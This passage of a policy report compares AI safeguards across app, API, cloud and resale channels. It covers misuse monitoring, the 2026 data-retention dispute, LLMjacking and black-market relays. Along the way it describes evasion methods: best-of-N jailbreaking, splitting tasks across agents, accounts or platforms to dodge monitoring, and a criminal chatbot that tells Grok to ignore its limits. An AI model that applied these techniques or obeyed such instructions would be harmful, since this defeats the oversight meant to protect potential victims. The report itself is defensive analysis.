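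Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out why the channels differ. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other and repeated it five times, which limited the effects of model updates and let them measure chance variation. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search. Across nine benchmarks, which mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, the API was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app. It also gave more consistent answers.

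They then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' standing instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. But the average accuracy gap, regardless of which channel did better, hardly changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no clear effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. Ordinary settings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Standing instructions could still explain it, since the copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and so could hidden filters or different versions of the model.

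| Test | Standing instructions | Model version | Filters | Settings | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipphardt and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | Matched by name | No | Memory only | Partly |
| Steel and colleagues | No | Matched by name for Claude only | Visible blocks only | No | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Matched by name | No | Mostly | Yes |
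| Fedorinina and colleagues | No | No | No | No | In the API only |

Models with the same name may not have the same weights, and companies rarely reveal exactly which version produced an answer. Both Kirgis et al. and Steel et al. reached the models through OpenRouter, a broker for many companies' models. As Steel et al. point out, a broker may send a request to the developer's own service or to another host, so their results may partly reflect the broker's choices. Developers could separate the causes by running the same weights with one layer switched off at a time, but outsiders can't.

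### What refusal rates say about misuse

A channel that refuses less doesn't necessarily give more dangerous help. Many of the statements Lipphardt and colleagues used were legitimate questions, so a fuller answer may simply have been a better one. The study included no harmless questions for comparison, so it's hard to tell careful safeguards from a general tendency to refuse.

In the audit by Steel and colleagues, only 5 percent of attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded, because the app blocked 87 percent of the conversations. But its filter was crude and tended to block the harmless opening messages, before the attacker had asked for anything dangerous. It might also have blocked an ordinary user's innocent question about the same subject.

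Warnings are a poor measure of safety too. The systems offered a crisis line or similar help in 49 of the self-harm conversations, but in three of those they also supplied the harmful content. A judge that treats warnings as a sign of strictness could rate such an answer as more careful than one with no warning and no harmful content.

Success rates also give very different harms equal weight. ChatGPT helped with sexual images in all six attempts on each channel, but Steel and colleagues tested only whether it would give guidance or point to tools, not whether it would make the images. They considered this less dangerous than some of the self-harm content, which a user could act on directly. If one channel more often produced insults and another more often produced usable instructions for violence, the first could have the higher success rate but do less harm.

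Repeated attempts narrow the gap further. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 38 percent chance of success in ChatGPT's app and a 62 percent chance through the API. A misuser would need an average of about 2.6 attempts in the app (1 ÷ 0.38) and 1.6 through the API (1 ÷ 0.62). Switching would save about one attempt, which may not be worth the trouble of learning to use an API. Within three attempts, 76 percent of misusers would succeed in the app and 95 percent through the API. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests fail every time, but repeated tests often disagree, which suggests that trying again often works.

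At Claude's 2 percent rate, the same calculation gives an average of 50 attempts. A developer monitoring the account could notice a pattern in that many failures. None of these tests measured monitoring, which also differs between channels, so they can't show how long someone could keep attempting misuse on either channel before being stopped.

The tests provide the least evidence about the most severe misuse. Steel and colleagues included explosives and mass-casualty attacks, but none of these studies set out to compare the app and the API on biological weapons or cyberattacks, where OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate their classifiers. A gap in how a model discusses religion or a user's delusions may not carry over to those subjects, and similar refusal rates on everyday subjects wouldn't show that both channels have working classifiers for biology. Comparing the channels on these subjects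 would require testing the same model in both at the same time and having experts judge how much the answers would help an attacker.

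## Misuse monitoring on developer and cloud channels

A misuser who needs 50 attempts to get one useful answer will succeed only if nobody acts on the other 49. Whether anyone does depends on who can see the traffic, how long they keep it and whether they can link it to a person. The developer controls all of this in its own app. On an API or a cloud platform, the developer shares the monitoring with operators and with companies such as Amazon and Google, and some customers don't want the developer to keep any records.

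### How OpenAI checks a request

If someone uses OpenAI's API to ask GPT-5.6 Sol for help combining several software flaws into an attack on a company's network, the model may refuse. Whether or not it does, the fast classifier recognises the subject as cybersecurity and passes the conversation to the slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks any answer that belongs to a high-risk category.

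If an account sets off these checks often enough, OpenAI reviews the whole account, first with automated systems and sometimes with a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to action even where the work might have a legitimate use. Instead of suspending the account, OpenAI may suggest that the user apply for trusted access.

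OpenAI tested the two automatic steps on deliberately difficult cases. Together they caught 80.6 percent of the risky cybersecurity material and 94.8 percent of the risky biology material. Misses tend to come together, because a jailbreak that gets past the reasoner once will probably get past it again. The chance of catching at least one of three risky cybersecurity requests is therefore probably lower than the 99.3 percent (1 − 0.194³) expected if misses were independent. In every round of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute found cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked across many requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it learned about, but the institute expected to find more. These results date from July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains how the company strengthened its cyber protections again in September for GPT-6 Astra.

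### Differences between OpenAI's own channels

OpenAI's thresholds for acting against an account vary by product, and it doesn't disclose them, but some other differences between its API and Codex are visible. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The API returns an error code, which the customer's software has to handle. Codex also has a sandbox that limits what the coding agent can reach, while customers who build agents on the API have to set such limits themselves. The sandbox difference matters more for accidents than for misuse, since an attacker would leave the limits out.

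If an API customer's suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off their access to the model, apparently for seven days, unless they appeal successfully. Customers with zero data retention face the same thresholds, and OpenAI can also block their individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI's developer guidance describes these blocks as an additional measure for such customers. The system card, however, describes blocking risky answers in all GPT-5.6 conversations, so it is unclear how often other API customers have individual requests blocked.

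Some traces of misuse remain under zero data retention. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI must keep some kind of tally to apply its thresholds. But the content is lost, including all the requests that weren't flagged.

OpenAI has separate arrangements with some large API customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity or coding traffic. It either preserves their most seriously flagged content so that its staff can investigate, or exchanges information about threats with them.

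### One abuser among 10,000 users

Unless an operator attaches safety identifiers, the developer sees all of the operator's end users as one busy account. Operators may leave identifiers out because they have promised their users privacy or don't want a supplier to know who their customers are, and some let people use the product without an account. Anthropic lets operators decide whether to pass on user IDs and asks those that do to hash them first, which turns each ID into a code that is hard to reverse.

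Suppose a coding app has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and one of them is using it to break into other people's computers. The developer's classifiers flag one in 1,000 honest requests and 80 percent of the abuser's. Together, the honest users produce about 200 flags a day, and the abuser produces 16.

Without safety identifiers, the developer sees one account with 216 flags instead of 200. The daily total would typically vary by about 14 from chance alone, so the abuser hardly stands out. If the total passes the threshold, the developer may cut off the whole app. That would leave 9,999 honest people without the service for up to a week, and the abuser could sign up for a different app the same afternoon.

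With identifiers, the developer can count each user's flags. An honest user is flagged about once every 50 days and the abuser 16 times a day, or 800 times as often. The developer can suspend the abuser and leave everyone else alone. It can presumably also act on weaker evidence, because a mistake would now interrupt one person's work instead of 10,000 people's.

The abuser can respond by opening more accounts. Spreading the same requests over 16 accounts would leave one flag a day on each, still 50 times the usual rate. The abuser would need 800 accounts to bring each one down to the usual rate, which would be hard if the app checks identities but perhaps not if it asks only for an email address. Identifiers also work only if the operator supplies them honestly. An unauthorised reseller could leave them out or attach a new one to every request.

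### What a history of requests can reveal

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each version has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 300 versions have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A check on single requests would stop about 297 of them and miss about three, but anyone looking at the whole history would see 300 near-copies of the same prompt.

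Other attackers split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator could ask either question or both, so this history gives the developer a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove misuse. A longer history may also clear an innocent customer by showing that the questions were part of months of ordinary maintenance.

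Usage histories also help detect stolen credentials. A thief's requests may be routine for a security company but very odd for the accounting firm whose credentials were stolen. The developer can notice this only if it knows how the firm usually uses the model.

AI agents make splitting easier because they can divide the work among themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking a single request to one of those agents would have covered only a small part of the operation.

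An attacker can leave each company with an incomplete history by splitting the work between Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, if each company keeps its own records. If records are deleted after 30 days, an attacker can also wait more than a month between steps, so that the record of one step is gone before the next begins, unless the earlier step was suspicious enough for the developer to keep its record.

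### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under this policy, Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. This changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected businesses that had zero data retention, either directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform.

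Anthropic's staff couldn't read the records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deleted everything except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

Amazon Bedrock customers had the most reason to object. Bedrock had previously kept their data inside AWS, where developers such as Anthropic never saw it, and many companies had approved Bedrock for that reason. To use Fable 5, customers had to accept a setting that let AWS share their traffic with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher whose criticism InfoQ reported, argued that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He also complained that security teams had no warning, because the setting appeared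 at the same time as the models. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. Another user, who handled health data, had the contract with AWS that US law requires for patient records, but no such contract with Anthropic.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, citing a US export control order unrelated to retention. The argument over data resumed when the models later returned.

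On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When automated systems find a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and uses this to decide whether to act. The customer gets a full alert and can send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

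Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime.

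*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after customers pushed back. The retreat was partial, because customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, although they now controlled where it was stored (The Stack). Everyone outside the enterprise programme remained under the June rule. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to compromise, because businesses provide most of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

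### Privacy and safety

Many of the people whose privacy is at stake never chose to use an AI model. A law firm's prompts contain its clients' secrets, and a hospital's contain its patients' records. The firm or hospital may have promised that no outsider would read them, and the law may forbid outsiders from doing so. Even where a new company may lawfully hold the data, a business using the model has to notify its own customers, update contracts and check how that company stores the data.

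Storing text also exposes it to theft and government demands. Farris was particularly worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. Almost all of the stored text is innocent. If the developer kept everything from the coding app for 30 days, it would hold about 6 million requests, of which 600 came from the abuser.

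Those 600 requests could still seriously harm people who, like the law firm's clients, had no say in the matter. If the abuser breaks into a hospital's network, patients may lose both their privacy and their treatment. The safety case for keeping the text is that some attacks show up only in a history of requests, which nobody can review once it has been deleted.

Customers with zero data retention need monitoring even though they are often banks and other established companies that the developer has approved. Their trusted status makes their credentials more valuable to a thief, who also gets an account whose requests disappear after processing. If a developer watched everyone else's traffic for a month but kept no history for these customers, their accounts could become the weakest channel for anyone able to steal a password. Monitoring also protects the customers, who may not know about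 the theft.

Neither side has shown how large the risk it warns about is. Anthropic and OpenAI describe kinds of attack that a history can reveal, but they don't say in their announcements how many attacks they would otherwise have missed. The objections InfoQ collected are about what could happen to the stored data and include no case of a leak. The safety case is strongest for the most capable models, because their misuse could do the most damage, and Anthropic limited its rule to those models.

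Customer-controlled storage addresses much of the privacy concern, because automated systems can search the data for patterns without giving the developer's staff access to it. But it weakens human review, which Anthropic accepts is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the reviewer works for the customer. This suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, since its security team wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, or if the customer operates a product and would rather not lose a paying user who is misusing it.

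OpenAI's design makes it better able to act against a guilty customer, because OpenAI receives an alert too. But its staff know only the category and severity, so they may have to decide whether to suspend a bank without seeing what the bank did. An innocent customer could share the text to show that it did nothing wrong, unless confidentiality rules forbid this.

### The rules in force in December 2026

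Anthropic's 30-day rule is still the default on every platform for its Covered Models (Fable and Mythos, version 5 and later). Older Claude models keep their previous terms. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November, so eligible customers can start moving their records into their own storage.

The interim exemption also continues for eligible customers, who may use Fable with zero data retention in their internal business applications. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer the same terms to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse. On Bedrock, AWS has set an end date of 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1.

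OpenAI also keeps API traffic for up to 30 days by default, so the two companies differ mainly in the exceptions they allow. Customers that want less storage need OpenAI's approval. After written notice, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and use one of the last two arrangements in the table instead.

| OpenAI API arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers |
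|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI keeps them in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| Modified abuse monitoring | OpenAI leaves them out of those logs, but some product features may store them |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI leaves them out of the logs and turns off storage in its main text services |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them and automated systems monitor them |
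| Private retention | OpenAI stores them encrypted, and its staff don't review them unless the law requires it |
| Safety retention | OpenAI may keep and read what its classifiers flag |

The one exception throughout is that OpenAI keeps an image for a person to review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in it, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material.

A customer can choose different settings for different projects within the same account, but some services, including fine-tuning and file storage, don't qualify for zero data retention. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe has to use one of the alternatives to the default settings.

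### Who monitors each cloud platform

The Bedrock setting that replaced June's keeps Fable traffic inside AWS, and AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic still decides which Claude customers qualify for zero data retention. The table shows how the work is divided for Fable models, including the new system's position as Pogorelec reported it in late November.

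| Channel | Who holds the default 30-day records | Who runs Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated in Anthropic's guidance | Not yet available |

Two of these channels run on Amazon's cloud, but Anthropic's systems monitor customers of Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon's monitor customers of Bedrock.

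The companies have said less about whether monitoring is equally good everywhere. AWS doesn't publish the error rates of its abuse detection or the number of flags that lead to human review, and it doesn't say whether it uses the same classifiers as Anthropic. It promises not to share stored prompts and answers with developers, but that promise doesn't settle whether it tells Anthropic when it suspends someone. If it doesn't, someone AWS removes for misusing Claude could start again on Google Cloud with a clean record.

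Monitoring of OpenAI's models on Bedrock has a clearer gap, because AWS keeps only flagged traffic for those models. If someone asked two harmless-looking questions through OpenAI's API, OpenAI would keep both for up to 30 days. If neither question set off a classifier on Bedrock, AWS would have no record of them and could not connect them.

Operators carry the rest of the responsibility. OpenAI makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and AWS holds its customers responsible for what their end users submit and generate. When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account's owner to ask about it. The operator may be the only one that knows who the user is, but it usually has less experience of spotting misuse than the developer, and a small operator may have nobody assigned to look for it.

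## Resold and stolen access

A reseller is anyone who sells on access to a model, with or without the developer's permission. An honest operator can help the developer find a user who is misusing the model, but many resellers hide their customers because the developer has barred them or because the account belongs to somebody else. Reselling grew into a large trade in 2026, but much of it has little to do with getting past refusals.

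### Four ways to get access through someone else

In authorised resale, a company sells access to a model under a contract with the developer, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. The contract can specify who checks customers, who runs the classifiers and who keeps records.

Some resellers serve regions the developer has barred. They open accounts in a permitted country and forward requests from customers elsewhere. Others pool accounts, using a server called a relay to spread many customers' requests across them. A thief with stolen credentials uses a real customer's account, and that customer pays the bill. These methods overlap, since a relay that serves a barred region may run partly on stolen accounts.

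All four kinds of request still reach the developer's model, so refusal training still applies, and the developer's classifiers usually do too. Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer are less effective.

| Case | Refusal training and classifiers | Identity checks and regional limits | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised resale | Work, if the contract covers classifiers | Work, if the reseller carries them out | Reach the customer, if the reseller cooperates |
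| Resale to barred regions | Work | Apply to the reseller, not the buyer | Close the reseller's account, and the buyer uses another |
| Pooled accounts | Work on single requests | Apply to whoever opened each account | Close one account among many |
| Stolen credentials | Work at the victim's settings | The victim has already passed them | Cut off the victim along with the thief |

Pooling also makes it harder to monitor an abuser over time, because their requests may be spread across 50 accounts and mixed with other people's traffic. A reseller that hides its customers also has little reason to supply accurate safety identifiers. A stolen account is easier to spot if the developer knows how its owner normally uses the model.

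Stolen access does the most damage when it comes with relaxed safeguards. Unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

### How resellers make switching easier

Resellers can make misuse cheaper, easier and less risky. They can charge less because they buy access in bulk or steal it, their ready-made chat windows reduce the effort and skill needed, and a buyer who is banned loses only a cheap subscription.

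In the earlier example where half of 100 misusers could use only the app, extra protection on the app cut misuse from 80 people to 45. Now suppose a reseller puts a chat window on the API and charges the equivalent of 5 points, for a total cost of 35 points. About 32 of the 50 people who could use only the app now misuse the model, up from 10. Total misuse rises to about 67 people, so most of the benefit of the app's extra protection disappears.

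### Resale into China

American developers don't allow people in China to use their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, describes how resellers provide access anyway. The resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The article calls these sales illegal and argues that the US government already has the tools to act against the sellers.

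One occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were reselling access to Anthropic's models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, which is much harder to check.

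According to IANS, the buyers include academics and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code and are keen to try new versions. 안 (2026), a columnist for ZDNet Korea, puts the price of resold access at about 10 percent of the official price. So deep a discount suggests that someone else is paying for much of the use, either a developer giving away trial credit or the victim of a theft.

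### Relays and pooled accounts

Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays serving users in China in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The relays issue their own access keys to customers, so the developer sees only the relay.

In one cluster of 304 relays, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 in eight days. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API and sent it 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests. It says the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the ratio would also fit ordinary programming, because coding agents send a lot of existing code with each request and may get back only a few changed lines.

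Some users of pooled accounts have hostile aims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group, known for targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia, that used software for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another China-linked group tried a program that automates opening and cancelling paid accounts. Bans do little to deter users who can replace an account with almost no effort. Google concludes that attackers want to avoid both safety limits and bills, and that pooling can hide one person's pattern of use from safety monitoring.

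### Stolen credentials

Security researchers call the theft of access to a large language model "LLMjacking", a term from the security company Sysdig. Researchers published the first cases in mid-2024. On one day that July, attackers sent more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, according to CyberInsider's report on Sysdig's findings.

In November 2026, Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published a larger study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). It draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated at banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms in the Americas and Asia Pacific. According to its main figures, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves.

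*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case from the study in which thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. In another case, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one company with almost $1 million in costs. Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, so they had little reason to monitor them.

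These cases were serious enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so the typical theft is probably smaller. The figures also measure the victims' bills, not what the buyers did with the models. Google found that some thieves used the access for their own operations and some sold it to other attackers.

The trade in stolen AI access is becoming more specialised, with some groups breaking in and others running the resale. Techzine reported an early sign of this in January 2026. Researchers' decoy systems had recorded 35,000 attack sessions by linked groups that found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access. Google expects thieves to favour selling access over their older practice of mining cryptocurrency with stolen computing power.

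### Microsoft's lawsuit

One earlier case has a much clearer connection to safeguards. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using keys stolen from customers to access Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. It sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Microsoft alleged that the group made software for generating harmful images with the service and resold access with instructions.

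The group used stolen keys to get past identity checks and payment, but it had to defeat the image filters separately. This was safeguard arbitrage because the group's customers wanted pictures that the ordinary service would have refused to make, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Suspected members then began blaming each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It had also revoked the stolen access and strengthened the service's safeguards. The lawsuit disrupted one group, but Google's later findings show that the wider trade continued.

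### A criminal chatbot built on Grok

Some resellers openly sell to criminals and advertise that the model won't refuse requests. In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined a chatbot that promised criminals an answer to everything, for $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, found that the sellers had no model of their own. They forwarded requests to Grok with a standing instruction to ignore its limits, then sold the answers.

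The website's code named Grok as the main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, since sellers can make a chatbot give any name they like. The code also listed Claude for long documents, but Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nothing else confirmed this and that the code didn't show how the sellers got access to Claude.

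In 2025, The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covered two similar tools, one of which also ran on Grok. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described another supposedly independent criminal model that relied on commercial APIs.

Buyers of these products don't have to find a jailbreak themselves, because the seller finds one that serves every customer. But the seller still has to get past Grok's refusals, and needs a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working. ThreatDown doesn't say how often Grok followed the added instruction. The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which would be only about eight messages per user.

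Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and resale. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of 19 August, neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved. Closing the whole service would also require several suppliers to act, because the hosting company, the payment processor and the model's developer each see only their own part of it.

Other sellers cheat their customers. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a Russian study of supposed hacking AIs that cost between $60 and $700. Leaked code showed that one of them was an open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. It mostly summarised public articles on cybersecurity, and its advertised attack features didn't exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. The buyers got a channel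 with few restrictions that lacked the capability they wanted.

### What buyers want

The studies don't divide resold traffic by motive, but most of the evidence from China points to people who want a better model than they can get at home, or the same model for less money. These buyers don't need a channel with weaker refusals, because the model would have helped them with their code anyway.

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after a new US model comes out. Buyers seem to want the newest model, though Chainalysis can't confirm why payments rise.

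Some buyers want answers from a strong model to train a rival one, a technique called distillation. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this on a large scale. Anthropic had earlier accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting each account's requests would have revealed little.

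Distillation doesn't always need a reseller. Google's February report describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning, and similar attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide, often through legitimate API access. Most such prompts can be harmless individually, so refusal training does little to stop the copying. Account limits and classifiers that detect copying matter more. If a copier picks a relay because those safeguards are weaker there, that is still weakest-channel arbitrage, but it exploits differences in account limits and copying detection rather than in refusals.

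Some access is resold to people who want harmful answers, as the Microsoft case, the Grok chatbot and the state-linked groups Google described show. These sales are probably a minority of the trade, and if so, closing 1,000 relays would prevent far less misuse than one would expect from the number. Ordinary customers still matter for safety, because their traffic hides the dangerous requests and their money keeps the relays running. Distillation can also cause harm later. Anthropic warns that copied models may lack the original's protections, which would make them outside options for people seeking harmful answers.

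Developers could measure better than outsiders whether people buy resold access to get weaker safeguards. They could identify a set of resale accounts and compare how often their classifiers flag dangerous requests from those accounts and from ordinary ones. A much higher rate on the resale accounts would suggest that buyers are seeking weaker safeguards, while similar rates would suggest that they mostly want a lower price or access they can't otherwise get.

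### Countermeasures

Companies can scan public code for keys that their programmers have published by mistake, and cancel those keys. This costs little and doesn't harm honest users, but it misses credentials stolen in other ways. It also has to be quick. A thief who runs up charges of $100,000 a day adds more than $4,000 an hour, so a nightly scan may come too late.

Spending caps and quotas limit the damage from a stolen key before anyone notices the theft. A cap of $1,000 a day would have prevented 99 percent of a $100,000 loss. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because $1,000 still buys 10,000 messages at the Grok chatbot's price of ten cents each, and an attacker may need only one useful answer. A low cap can also interrupt service for an honest business on a busy day. Blocking AI services that a company doesn't use avoids this problem and would have helped the victims who had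 never switched them on. Google also recommends restricting each key to certain models and using login methods that resist phishing.

Checks on new customers make it harder to open accounts in bulk. According to IANS, resellers have responded by setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. Their paperwork may be valid, so to catch these companies a developer has to find out who owns them and whether their use fits their stated business. These checks mean more delay and intrusion for real start-ups in the same countries.

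Detecting linked accounts deals with pooling more directly. Google suggests that developers look for network signs of the servers relays use, and Team Cymru has given the affected companies the addresses it found, though such lists go out of date as relays move. The first 10,867 addresses were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so no single host could shut down most of the trade. Payment records are another lead, but only 40 of the 100 services Chainalysis surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. Detection could also flag legitimate users by mistake, because a university or a legitimate broker may send thousands of people's requests from a few addresses too.

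Unlike an account ban, prosecution can reach the people behind the accounts. It works best where the sellers live in a country that will cooperate, and three of Microsoft's four named defendants lived outside the United States and its close allies. The law may also be unclear. Chainalysis says that the US government bars Chinese users from these models, while Feldman et al. describe a ban by the companies. Theft and fraud are crimes either way, but a reseller who pays for real accounts and breaks only the developer's terms is harder to prosecute than one who breaks export controls.

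Resale prices could help show whether these measures are working. If accounts become harder to get and keep, relays should have to charge more than a tenth of the official price, but a surge in demand would also raise prices.

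## Versions with fewer restrictions for vetted users and partners

Anthropic and OpenAI give some vetted users versions of their models with fewer restrictions, and some of these users' accounts are among the most worth stealing. Whether such a version is a weak channel depends on how hard it is to get access and how much harm someone could do by misusing it.

### One model, three sets of safeguards

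Anthropic released a version for vetted users before its public one. In April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. It later added roughly 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. In early June, Anthropic wrote that it still did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

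On 9 June, Anthropic decided that it now had the safeguards it needed for a public release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, rerouting flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and gave Glasswing partners the same model under the name Mythos 5.

Anthropic made Fable's classifiers broad on purpose. The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. In biology, earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons. Anthropic now blocked most biology and chemistry requests, because it worried about well-funded groups and because the model had become good at real scientific problems. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone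 design a dangerous virus.

The classifiers triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about these subjects. A virologist's requests would have been rerouted nearly every time. The figure also combines dangerous requests with false alarms, so it doesn't show how much misuse the classifiers caught.

Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the fallback to Opus switched off, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also offered outsiders payment for jailbreaks, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks and aims to make them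 slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

Each group of vetted users got only the restrictions relevant to its work lifted.

| Version, as announced in June 2026 | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| Public (Fable 5) | Rerouted | Mostly rerouted |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Allowed | Mostly rerouted |
| Biology researchers (planned) | Rerouted | Allowed |

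Anthropic calls the biology version Fable 5 in one part of its announcement and Mythos 5 in another, so the name does not reliably indicate which safeguards apply.

Lifting only one set of restrictions for each user limits the damage from a mistake in vetting. Someone who steals a biologist's account gets no extra help with hacking. Vetting also covers only one kind of work, so checking that a laboratory is real and studies vaccines gives no reason to trust it with tools for breaking into networks.

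### Changes up to version 5.2

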